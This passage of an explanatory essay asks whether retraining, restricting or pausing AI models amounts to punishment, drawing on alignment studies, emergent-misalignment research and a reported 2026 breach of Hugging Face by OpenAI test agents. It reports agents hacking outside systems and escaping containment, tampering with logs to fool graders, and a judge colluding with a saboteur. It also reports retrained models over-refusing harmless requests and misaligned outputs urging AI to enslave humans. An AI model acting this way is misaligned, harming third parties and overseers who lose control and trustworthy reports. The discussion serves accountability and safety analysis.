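| Reward for bad answer | Reward for good answer | Change if the model gives the bad answer (20% of the time) | Change if it gives the good answer (80% of the time) | Average change |
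|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 0 | +1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.08 |
| +1 | +2 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.08 |

The average, or expected, update is identical in all three schemes, although an observer would describe them quite differently. In the top row the trainer penalises bad answers and ignores good ones, in the middle row it rewards good answers and ignores bad ones, and in the bottom row it rewards both, but the good ones more.

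This holds for any constant. Adding an amount *c* to every reward changes the average update by *c* times the average of the bracket at the end of the formula, which is always zero. For the bad answer, that average is 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2) = 0.16 − 0.16 = 0. On average, training responds only to the difference between the rewards, so it doesn't matter where zero falls on the reward scale.

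Single updates can still differ a lot. Under the bottom scheme, if a model happens to give the bad answer, its chance of giving it again rises from 20 to about 36 per cent. The more frequent good answers eventually outweigh this effect. Developers reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, commonly the average score of several answers to the same question, so an answer that scores 7 when the average is 8 counts as −1. The invariance applies to a constant added once per answer. In a long task with a reward at every step, a constant bonus per step would favour longer runs, so the model could learn something different.

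The expected update therefore does not settle whether the developer punished a model or merely rewarded it less. A dog may likewise learn to stay off the sofa equally well from a shock or a withheld biscuit. The shock is plainly worse for the dog, but we know this from other evidence that shocks hurt. The argument about constants shows only that the minus sign is not evidence of harm. Something in training could still be bad for a model, but anyone who thinks that training hurts a model needs other evidence.

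### Whether retraining is a sanction

Retraining resembles a sanction in that it is deliberate, is often a response to a fault, and changes how the model behaves afterwards. Courts send speeding drivers on courses and professional bodies order careless doctors to retrain, and people regard both as sanctions even though the aim is improvement. Retraining also acts on the model that produced the conduct, whereas a fine on the developer affects the model only if the developer then changes it. If rehabilitation is a proper aim of punishment, retraining can pursue it more directly than prison can.

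But the speeding driver gives up a Saturday, usually pays for the course, and would rather not go. Without those burdens, the course would just be a lesson. Nobody has shown that a model bears any comparable burden when its weights change, and the argument for calling retraining a sanction doesn't include one.

Retraining also doesn't need to work by deterrence, as the drivers' course may when other people hear about it and slow down. Nothing in OpenAI's posts suggests that the possibility of a rollback influenced GPT-4o's answers. Announcing a penalty to a model in advance is different, because the model can at least take the announcement as input.

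A developer can also make the same change before any fault has occurred. Had OpenAI foreseen the flattery, it could have corrected its rewards in March and trained the same model without the problem. That would have been good engineering even though the model had done nothing wrong, whereas it would be unjust to imprison a driver before a crash. This suggests that the improvement justifies the retraining, and that the developer only learned from the fault that retraining was needed.

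A measure's purpose can make it a penalty only if the measure imposes a burden. Defenders of the term "sanction" can point out that confinement is quarantine for an infectious patient and punishment for a prisoner, and argue that the same change to a model's weights could likewise be maintenance on one occasion and a sanction on another. But the patient and the prisoner both lose their liberty. On present evidence, retraining is a correction, in Cranefield and Oren's terms a guarantee of non-repetition, and its value depends on whether it prevents the fault from recurring.

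### Ten faults and 1,601 attempts to correct them

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the largest recent test of this. They did the work at Anthropic, through its fellows programme, and at the University of California, Berkeley. An alignment failure is behaviour by a model that departs from what its makers want. They chose ten, including sycophancy, deception, invented facts, social bias, leaking private information, and exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing the task. For each failure, they picked a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion weights, that showed it clearly.

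Five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to correct each failure. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper on it. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program then scored the result and posted it on a leaderboard that all five agents could read. The rules barred the agents from training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.

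Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

A model that rises from 40 to 70 out of 100 has closed half its gap to 100, (70 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40). Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test. With two tests, this is the square root of the product of the two shares, so closing 90 per cent of one gap and 40 per cent of the other gives 60 per cent. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall.

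According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed from 26 per cent of the gap for sycophancy to 96 per cent for exploiting flawed measures. For deception, the average over several runs was 85 per cent. In all ten cases, the top method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Sycophancy, which is closely related to flattery, was the hardest failure to correct. The form measured was narrower than ChatGPT's failure, because it consisted of giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth.

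Twenty-eight human safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The contest was uneven because the humans had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise their proposals after seeing the results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which scored well partly by luck. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already reported in March that an automated agent could reduce sycophancy and political bias through further training.

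Most of the agents' methods did not use negative rewards. Of the 1,601 they proposed, 56 per cent trained the model on examples of good answers and 28 per cent on pairs in which one answer was better than the other. Reinforcement learning was rare, mainly because it takes longer than the 30 minutes the rules allowed. Anyone who equates retraining with punishment would have to count showing a model good answers, most of them adapted from its own, as punishment.

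Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much stronger model before its release. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65 per cent of the gap across all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. No customer had used the early version, so the training was not a response to an incident.

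This kind of correction can be cheap. Running one agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the processors. A large commercial model would cost more to retrain, but probably far less than the tens of millions of dollars its owner would lose if a regulator had it deleted. An order to retrain is therefore also a weak external sanction, unless it comes with a fine or a ban on using the model until the retraining is done.

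### How much of the fault remains

A retrained model can score well on tests and still have much of the original fault. Chen and colleagues also examined the retrained models with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations designed to provoke misconduct and another rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, although the agents had closed most of the gap on the deception tests. A model rated 5.7 still deceives people quite often when someone tries to make it.

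The range of tests was crucial. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single prompt injection test, the team's best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2 per cent of one gap and made the model worse on the other. When they repeated the experiment with three tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, each team improved on its own test, but on average hardly any of the improvement carried over to the tests it had not seen. A developer that corrects a model against the exact examples in a complaint may therefore end up with a model that handles those examples well and little else.

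A model may also behave better when it takes itself to be observed, so good conduct after retraining is incomplete evidence of correction.

The study's revised title reflects some of this caution. The study was first published as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is closer to the evidence because agents can only work against failures that somebody has already learned to measure. The study did not test whether the gains survive extended further training for other purposes, which commercial models often undergo. Both the auditor and the judge in the Petri tests were Anthropic models.

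*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, warns more broadly that automated safety research could produce convincing results containing errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving everyone confident in a model that is still faulty. Chen and colleagues reply that their agents worked on problems where fixed tests, not human impressions, determine success. This is a good answer for failures like prompt injection, but such tests would not have helped OpenAI in April 2025, when the tests looked fine and the only warning came from people who thought the model felt wrong. Monitors also caught Chen's agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, though none of these became a reported result.

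### What else the training changes

Training that improves one kind of conduct can damage others. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, but their check could detect only losses of roughly 11 to 13 percentage points or more. On a standard test of following precise instructions, such as keeping to a given format, the scores of the chosen methods fell in all ten cases. For five failures, including deception and leaking private information, they fell by 9.5 to 12 points. For exploiting flawed measures, where the correction looked most successful, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points. The samples were small, so some of these losses may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why scores on the instruction test fell in all ten cases.

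A model can easily look safer by refusing more requests. In a week-long experiment on a model with 32 billion weights, the agents tried to reduce ten failures at once. The highest safety score was 48.02, but that version also refused harmless requests, so the rules excluded it. The best version that passed scored 21.61. Of the 73 versions that the rules excluded, 69 refused too readily. A regulator that ordered a company to reduce harmful answers and measured nothing else might well get a model that also refuses harmless requests.

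Retraining can also have stranger side effects, changing behaviour unrelated to the training task. *Emergent Misalignment* (Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, and a fuller version appeared in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, but it also began to give malicious answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. These included a statement that AI should enslave humans and advice to a user who was tired of her husband to hire a killer. On a set of questions the researchers selected, it gave such answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original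 GPT-4o never did. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate was about 50 per cent.

Betley and colleagues ran several comparisons to find the cause. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. Another comparison used the same insecure code, but the user in each example asked for it openly, for instance to teach a computer security class. That also prevented the wider effect. What the training examples imply about the assistant's intentions seems to matter, as well as what they contain. One explanation is that a few internal features of a model contribute to many kinds of bad conduct, so training that strengthens one of them in programming strengthens it in other areas too.

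The *Nature* version added experiments that make the effect harder to attribute to programming alone. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 number sequences produced by a model instructed to be evil. It gave similar answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training material. They also tracked models throughout training and found that stopping early would not have been a simple remedy, because the programming habit and the general bad conduct did not develop in clearly separate stages. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for training on one such narrow task and did not find one that taught the task equally well while leaving the model better behaved in general.

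These experiments show that training on a small, narrow set of examples can change a model's conduct in unrelated areas, which even specialists did not expect. They do not show that training a model not to flatter would make it malicious, because they taught models something bad, whereas a developer correcting a fault tries to teach something good.

Undoing the damage is also uncertain. Research reviewed by Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of further training on harmless examples, even from an unrelated field, greatly reduced the bad conduct. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, later training on harmless material hid the bad conduct from general tests without removing it for requests resembling the original training. If this finding holds up, a corrected model can pass general tests and still fail in the circumstances that caused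 the trouble.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a model by adjusting its internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights. Training on risky financial advice had raised a 70-billion-weight model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the rate only to between 20 and 25 per cent, depending on the method. On a separate honesty test, however, the steered model did better than the original had before the financial-advice training, so a reviewer who saw only the honesty results would have thought the repair complete.

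### Keeping the correction in proportion

A proportionate sanction is no more severe than the wrong deserves. Retraining is not known to burden the model itself, so its proportionality has to be judged by its effects on everyone who uses the model afterwards.

Suppose a model handles a million conversations a day and commits some fault in 1 out of every 1,000. Retraining removes 85 per cent of these faults, preventing 850 a day. But if 5 per cent of conversations depend on following exact instructions, and the retrained model fails in an additional 10 per cent of those, there are 5,000 new failures a day. Retraining is probably still worthwhile if the original fault was deleting live databases, since a badly formatted table does far less harm, but probably not if the fault was an irritating tone. A company that counts only the faults it set out to remove would report success in both cases.

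Anyone who orders or approves retraining therefore needs test results from before and after, covering both the fault and conduct unrelated to the complaint. The tests should include harmless requests that the model should accept, and situations close to the one where it first went wrong. Even these tests will miss some problems. Betley's model had been taught to write bad code, and it gave murder advice when asked about marriage, a subject that a sensible engineer might not have thought to test.

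If the fault lies in a single permission, as it may with the database agent, removing that permission is more precise. A rollback is less precise because it removes the update's improvements along with its faults, but it restores a model whose behaviour the developer has already seen in ordinary use. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o in April 2025 because the earlier version was available and acceptable. If every earlier version has the same fault, the developer must either retrain the model and accept some side effects it cannot fully measure, or restrict what the model can do.

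## Restricting and pausing models after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI responded mainly with restrictions, which it applied over the next three months to models that had taken part in the breach and to models that had not.

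### From the July shutdown to the October restart

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI received a security alert on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day. According to its August technical report, OpenAI stopped the tests, blocked them from running again and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The company also halted all research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then decided case by case which runs could resume. In its first public account of the breach, OpenAI said its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

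Two OpenAI models took part in the breach. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, called Internal Model 1 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, though the copies being tested ran with reduced safeguards.

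By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the work that used Internal Model 1's family and locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it, and on 29 July it shut down another saved version it had overlooked. OpenAI kept the weights but moved them to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations.

A second concern arose on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and said that its largest planned training run remained on hold. It restarted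 that run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

On 20 September, a research model got out of a restricted training environment and reached a chatbot run by another company (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). OpenAI paused training of all its most capable models. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

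The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its training environments. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected those environments to other systems, and OpenAI patched the software and tightened network controls. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that this will continue until OpenAI considers its safeguards adequate.

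| What OpenAI restricted | Had that model taken part in the breach? | Who bore the cost | What would lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Model 1, its family and models derived from it, from July | Internal Model 1 had; OpenAI does not accuse the derived models | OpenAI's researchers | Approval of each use, with monitoring and limits on network access |
| Research runs that used code or internet tools, from July | The halt covered such runs whether or not their models had | OpenAI's researchers | A review of each run, and security changes where needed |
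| Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules, from August | No | OpenAI, and customers waiting for Astra | Moving the work to a more secure environment |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, for two weeks | Astra had not, and OpenAI accuses no other model in this group | OpenAI, and customers waiting for new models | Stronger security and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned training run, until 28 August | No, the run was for a future version of Astra | OpenAI | New safety and security requirements |
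| Training and internal use of the most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | The reason was a later escape by one research model | OpenAI | Repairs, plus better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No reported part | OpenAI, and would-be customers | Presumably, better results when OpenAI tests whether it stays within its authorised scope |

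OpenAI has not put a total on these costs. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for the investigation alone probably cost between 4 and 15 million dollars. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring will continue to require roughly 20 per cent of the computing power that the monitored models use. Hugging Face had to clean up after the intrusion into its systems, and none of the restrictions compensated it. OpenAI did work with the company on the investigation and give its staff access to OpenAI's models for defence.

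### Models that had done nothing

In Hart's standard case, punishment falls on an actual or supposed offender, for the offence. OpenAI did not consider Astra an offender, since it states that Astra was not involved in the breach. It held back Astra's training because the training environment was not secure enough for a model with its abilities. The largest run was meant to produce a later version of Astra, so the restriction on that run applied to a model that did not exist yet.

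Most of OpenAI's conditions for resuming concerned containment, monitoring and network connections. Neither remorse from a model nor greater damage in July could have changed the length of its pause. Similarly, a hospital that finds contaminated instruments in one operating theatre may close all its theatres until it has checked the sterilising equipment. The surgeons in the other theatres lose a week's work, but nobody is accusing them of anything, and they can return as soon as the equipment is clean.

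On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on another internal model from Astra's family regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this is a distinct model with different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The incident gave OpenAI a reason to examine Astra carefully, but it would be a poor reason to punish Astra, because a different model was responsible.

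The treatment of GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence that OpenAI was responding to danger rather than guilt. Sol had taken part in the breach, yet OpenAI kept selling it while much of the work on Astra was paused. If OpenAI had been acting on guilt, it would have restricted Sol more than Astra. It later tested both models in a scenario modelled on the breach, without the usual safeguards. Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did.

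Sol stayed in service because its commercial version comes with standing instructions, filters and monitoring that the tested copies lacked. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it in this kind of test. OpenAI ran all these tests on its own products, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but they explain why the company could keep selling Sol while restricting the other model involved.

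The quarantine of Internal Model 1 comes closest to an internal sanction, because OpenAI imposed it on that model after what it had done. But it worked like a safety recall. OpenAI also stopped the derived models, since they might have inherited the same habits. Some agents that came across the plan to attack Hugging Face had refused to join, and one wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." The quarantine covered any of these that ran on Internal Model 1, because they shared their weights with the attackers. This would be collective punishment if they were people, but it is a reasonable precaution for a set of weights that sometimes refuses and sometimes attacks.

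### DeBardeleben's accountability asymmetry

The losses in the table all fall on people and organisations. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that this is true of AI agents generally and that it undermines the usual reasons for trusting someone with a task. His main example comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where he works and where researchers run large physics simulations.

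Suppose a simulation keeps failing. The quickest way to make it finish may be to loosen a numerical tolerance or remove the check that reveals the problem, but either could invalidate the results. A scientist tempted to do this knows that colleagues may find out and that her job and reputation could suffer, which affects what she decides. Her employer relies on that deterrent, and on its view of her honesty, when giving her access to the machine.

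An AI agent given the same task may take the same shortcut. Afterwards, people investigate, retrain the model, cut its permissions or shut it down. DeBardeleben accepts that these interventions are real and useful. But in his view, the prospect of them puts no pressure on the agent when it chooses the shortcut, because it has no career or professional standing to lose. He uses the term *accountability asymmetry* for this mismatch, in which the people and institutions responsible for the system bear the consequences and the component that selected the action has no stake in them.

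DeBardeleben's argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious, or on people behaving better than machines. He also does not think that more foresight would solve the problem, because an agent may correctly predict that loosening the tolerance will hide an error and do it anyway, if its instructions and training favour finishing the job. In the breach, one agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and then returned to its goal. This fits his distinction between predicting a consequence and bearing one, although a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

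One objection is that nobody holds an autopilot or a medical device to account. We hold the manufacturer and the operator responsible, and they have every reason to make the device safe. DeBardeleben says that this is partly right and that his own argument depends on it. But he argues that liability affects the agent only through what the company does with the agent's permissions, tools and supervision. If the company changes none of these in advance, its liability determines who pays afterwards but does not prevent the shortcut.

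DeBardeleben would therefore build the missing discipline into how an organisation uses agents, by not letting the process that proposes an action also approve and audit it. One component might draft a change to the simulation, another might check it for scientific damage, and a gate might hold back sensitive changes until someone approves them. The checks have to be truly independent. He cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge that shared the objection declined to report it.

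DeBardeleben's claim that agents have nothing at stake is a little too simple for this case. OpenAI found that some of its agents had tried to erase or tamper with their own outputs and logs so that the automated graders would not discover they had cheated. These agents were responding to a possible consequence, the rejection of their answers. DeBardeleben anticipates something like this when he warns that a system with something to lose may conceal its defects or resist shutdown. His main point still holds, because a rejected answer concerned only the test, and no comparable consequence made the agents careful about Hugging Face.

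### Preventing harm without accountability

Someone who cares mainly about safety may find the asymmetry unimportant, because a model whose weights are in locked storage cannot break into anything, whether or not it minds being there. If this kind of incapacitation works well enough, society could do without accountable machines, just as it keeps bulls behind good fences instead of holding them accountable.

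This reply has real support. OpenAI had been monitoring the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in the tests that led to the breach. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Interrupting the agents at that point would have prevented the intrusion without any threat to them.

But a restriction imposed after a breach can't protect the first victim, and it works only if models can't get around it. OpenAI had already restricted the agents before they broke out, intending to keep them off the open internet. In early July, they knocked out part of the test environment. OpenAI tightened its controls on 5 and 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. Although the company worked much harder on security over the summer, a model still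 got out in September, and TechSpot reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed. Restriction therefore depends on how well people design and monitor it, and it becomes less effective as models get better at finding gaps.

Incapacitation also does not provide the explanation that Bovens's definition of accountability requires. Restricting Internal Model 1 prevented further harm by that model, but only people at OpenAI could tell Hugging Face why the company had let its tests continue after earlier warnings. DeBardeleben is right that restriction does not make a model accountable, though it can still protect people, as his critics rightly point out.

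### Who should answer

In late May, weeks before the breach, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alarm from a monitoring tool to the security tests, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the tests. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a further incident on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' communication was. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company found that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

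People had also shaped the agents' behaviour. In some of the training behind Internal Model 1, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded agents for getting round the limits of their tasks, and they did so more often as training went on. The test made this worse, because OpenAI gave persistent agents a good deal of time to work on problems that may have had no honest solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the breach.

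OpenAI said that "no human directed" the agents' actions. That is accurate for the individual steps, as DeBardeleben accepts, but he objects to saying that the model "went rogue". OpenAI had told the model to look for advanced ways of breaking into software, had weakened its tendency to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed. In his view, the agents kept pursuing the goal OpenAI had set them after the containment failed. Senior US officials, including FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, have also emphasised human responsibility.

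California has written part of this position into law. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI under California law, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that its agents had chosen the target themselves.

The law removes only one defence and does not make developers liable for everything their systems do. OpenAI could still deny that it was careless, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame somebody else's negligence. Hugging Face would still have to prove its case, and the warnings from May and June would probably matter more than anything the agents wrote. In the case of the deleted database, the developer could not argue that the agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that the customer had ignored clear instructions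 to keep a backup.

Calls to hold developers criminally liable go further, but the breach is a poor precedent for them. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional access without authorisation, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended this.

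A legislature could create an offence of recklessness, which usually means knowing of a serious risk and taking it without good reason. Supporters can argue that executives would take the threat of prison more seriously than a cost to the company. But a prosecutor would have to show that a particular person knew enough, and at OpenAI the leaders who handled the July incident were not the team that saw the first signs. The offence might be hardest to prove against the best-paid people, who often have the least contact with the logs. It might also encourage them to avoid learning what the logs show, unless the law also punished failing to set up proper reporting.

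### Letting the model take the blame

A company can take action against its model instead of answering for its own conduct. Suppose the developer of the database agent announces that it has identified the agent responsible and permanently withdrawn it. Customers may feel that the company has dealt with the culprit, and may not ask who gave the agent permission to delete live databases or why nobody had tested it on one.

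In Bovens's terms, the company should be the actor, explaining itself to a forum that can judge it. When the company disciplines a model, it can take over the forum's role by investigating the model, finding it at fault, choosing the penalty and deciding when the penalty ends. The word "sanction" makes this easier because it suggests that a wrongdoer has answered for something, even though the company, the only party able to answer, has acted as the forum instead.

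OpenAI accepted some of the responsibility itself. It published the warnings it had missed, conceded that some of them "should have triggered an earlier response", and let two outside AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour and publish their findings. The delays to its research were too serious to have been merely for show. But OpenAI also presented the August pause as proof that it had honoured an earlier commitment to slow down or stop when its safeguards fell short. The pause may well have been responsible, but the company needed it partly because its safeguards had already failed and others had been harmed.

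Quarantining Internal Model 1 alone would have achieved little, because another model trained with the same rewards could have learned the same habits, and the staff on call could again have let a test run on. OpenAI's more useful corrections addressed these causes. It is now training models to stop and report when a task is impossible, and it has set clearer rules on who must respond to an alarm, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

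OpenAI also chose when to end its own pauses. No outside body had to approve its restart on 1 October, whereas Cruise had to satisfy the California DMV to get its permits back. The public learned of OpenAI's restart three weeks later. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

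## Proposals to convict and punish an AI under criminal law

OpenAI decided for itself what to do with the models behind the Hugging Face breach. Some legal scholars want criminal courts to make such decisions by trying, convicting and sentencing AI systems. This would need a large change in the law, because courts can now convict only people and organisations such as companies.

### A crime with no culprit

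In 2015 Swiss police seized a computer program called Random Darknet Shopper. An art project gave the program $100 in bitcoin a week to spend in an online market and had the goods sent to a gallery. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The authorities eventually returned the program and all its purchases except the Ecstasy.

Prosecutors could have looked for human defendants in the exhibition case, since people had supplied the money and displayed the drugs. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which no person is at fault. A university uses an AI system to buy class materials for new students. From online discussions of engineering projects, the system learns to order radioactive material and has it shipped to student housing, where students die. The programmers and the university had lawful aims and took reasonable care, and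 nobody could have foreseen the order. Abbott and Sarch call this a "Hard AI Crime", an act that would be a crime if a person did it, but for which no identifiable person is criminally at fault.

Criminal law can already hold a person responsible for most harms involving AI. A thief who uses an AI system to empty bank accounts is guilty of fraud. If hackers try to steal currency and their program unexpectedly shuts down an electrical grid, they can be held responsible for the worse result too, much as a burglar can be convicted of murder when a startled householder dies of a heart attack. The remaining cases are the hard ones that Abbott and Sarch describe. In some, thousands of people each contributed a little to the software. In others, faults appear only when two competent programmers' code is combined, as when a driverless car starts aiming at people in striped shirts.

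No prominent real example existed when they wrote. The Hugging Face breach may be the closest so far, although someone at OpenAI might have faced charges if a law had prohibited reckless testing.

### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

The philosopher Robert Sparrow examined the problem in warfare in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*, which The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* summarises and disputes. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI system that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

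Sparrow considers three possible defendants and rejects them all. The programmers may have taken every reasonable precaution and warned the army that the weapon might choose wrong targets. The commander's orders did not determine what the weapon attacked. The machine did choose the target, but it can be held responsible only if people can punish it. Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering of a kind that would trouble us if we learned the machine was innocent, so destroying the machine or frustrating its goals would not be enough. He concludes that using such weapons is unjust because an army owes its enemies at least that someone accepts responsibility for their deaths.

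Engineers might one day build a machine that could suffer in the way punishment requires. Sparrow replies that such a machine would defeat the purpose of military robots, which is to avoid risking soldiers' lives, because armies would be risking the life of another being instead.

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller answer that a weapon is an engineered product like a bridge. They argue that nobody is to blame if a bridge properly designed to survive the worst rain in 500 years collapses in the worst rain in 1,000 years. They would accept autonomous weapons that endanger civilians less than a human army does, provided the risk is as low as technology allows. The Gradient objects that an army could also reduce risk by training its soldiers better, yet a well-trained soldier who shot prisoners would still be guilty. This is true, but it undermines Simpson and Müller's argument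 only if the robot makes choices in the sense that a soldier does.

Sparrow also excuses the commander too easily, because an officer who sends out a weapon knowing that nobody can predict its targets has made a decision of his own. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, describe a legal version of this idea, "foreseeable unforeseeability", under which using an unpredictable system is itself the fault. They add that courts might still excuse the user if the system's benefits outweighed its risks, so there would still be some deaths for which nobody was guilty.

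### Hallevy's sentences for software

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy is the best-known advocate of convicting AI systems of crimes. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), he proposed three models of liability.

*Perpetration via another* applies when someone uses an AI system as an instrument, as an adult might use a five-year-old to deliver drugs. If a competitor told the agent to erase the database, only the competitor would be guilty.

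The *natural-probable-consequence* model covers unplanned offences that someone should have foreseen. For example, a developer may have built the agent carelessly, or a thief may have sent the agent to copy customer records and the agent also wiped the database.

Under *direct liability*, a court convicts the AI system itself after establishing both the act and the mental state that the offence requires. Hallevy sees "no substantive legal difference" between convicting an AI system and convicting a corporation.

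Perpetration via another and natural-probable-consequence liability lead to sanctions on people. Only direct liability leads to sanctions on the AI itself, so it requires sentences that a court can carry out on software. Hallevy adapts human sentences for this purpose, replacing the death penalty with deletion and prison with a fixed period out of use.

Execution permanently removes an offender, and its supporters believe it gives a murderer what he deserves. Deletion can remove an AI system if the court finds every copy. This is feasible when one company keeps the model on its own servers, but hardly feasible when thousands of people have downloaded it. The developer may also still have the training data and code, and could use them to produce a very similar model. Deletion is even more doubtful as retribution, because it deprives a model of something, as execution does a person, only if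 the model's continued existence was worth something to it.

Prison keeps offenders away from the public, takes years of their lives, warns others and sometimes gives inmates a chance to change. A model out of use can't harm anyone in the meantime, but the other effects depend on facts about people that do not hold for stored weights. A stored model does not age or reflect on what it did. If nobody retrained the database agent during a five-year sentence, it would return to use with the same fault that led to its conviction. A commercial model would probably be obsolete by then, so its owner would lose about as much as if the court had ordered deletion.

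A suspension makes more sense when it ends with a repair, as Cruise's was supposed to. But its length then depends on how quickly engineers work, however serious the offence.

### Kaplan's coffee robot

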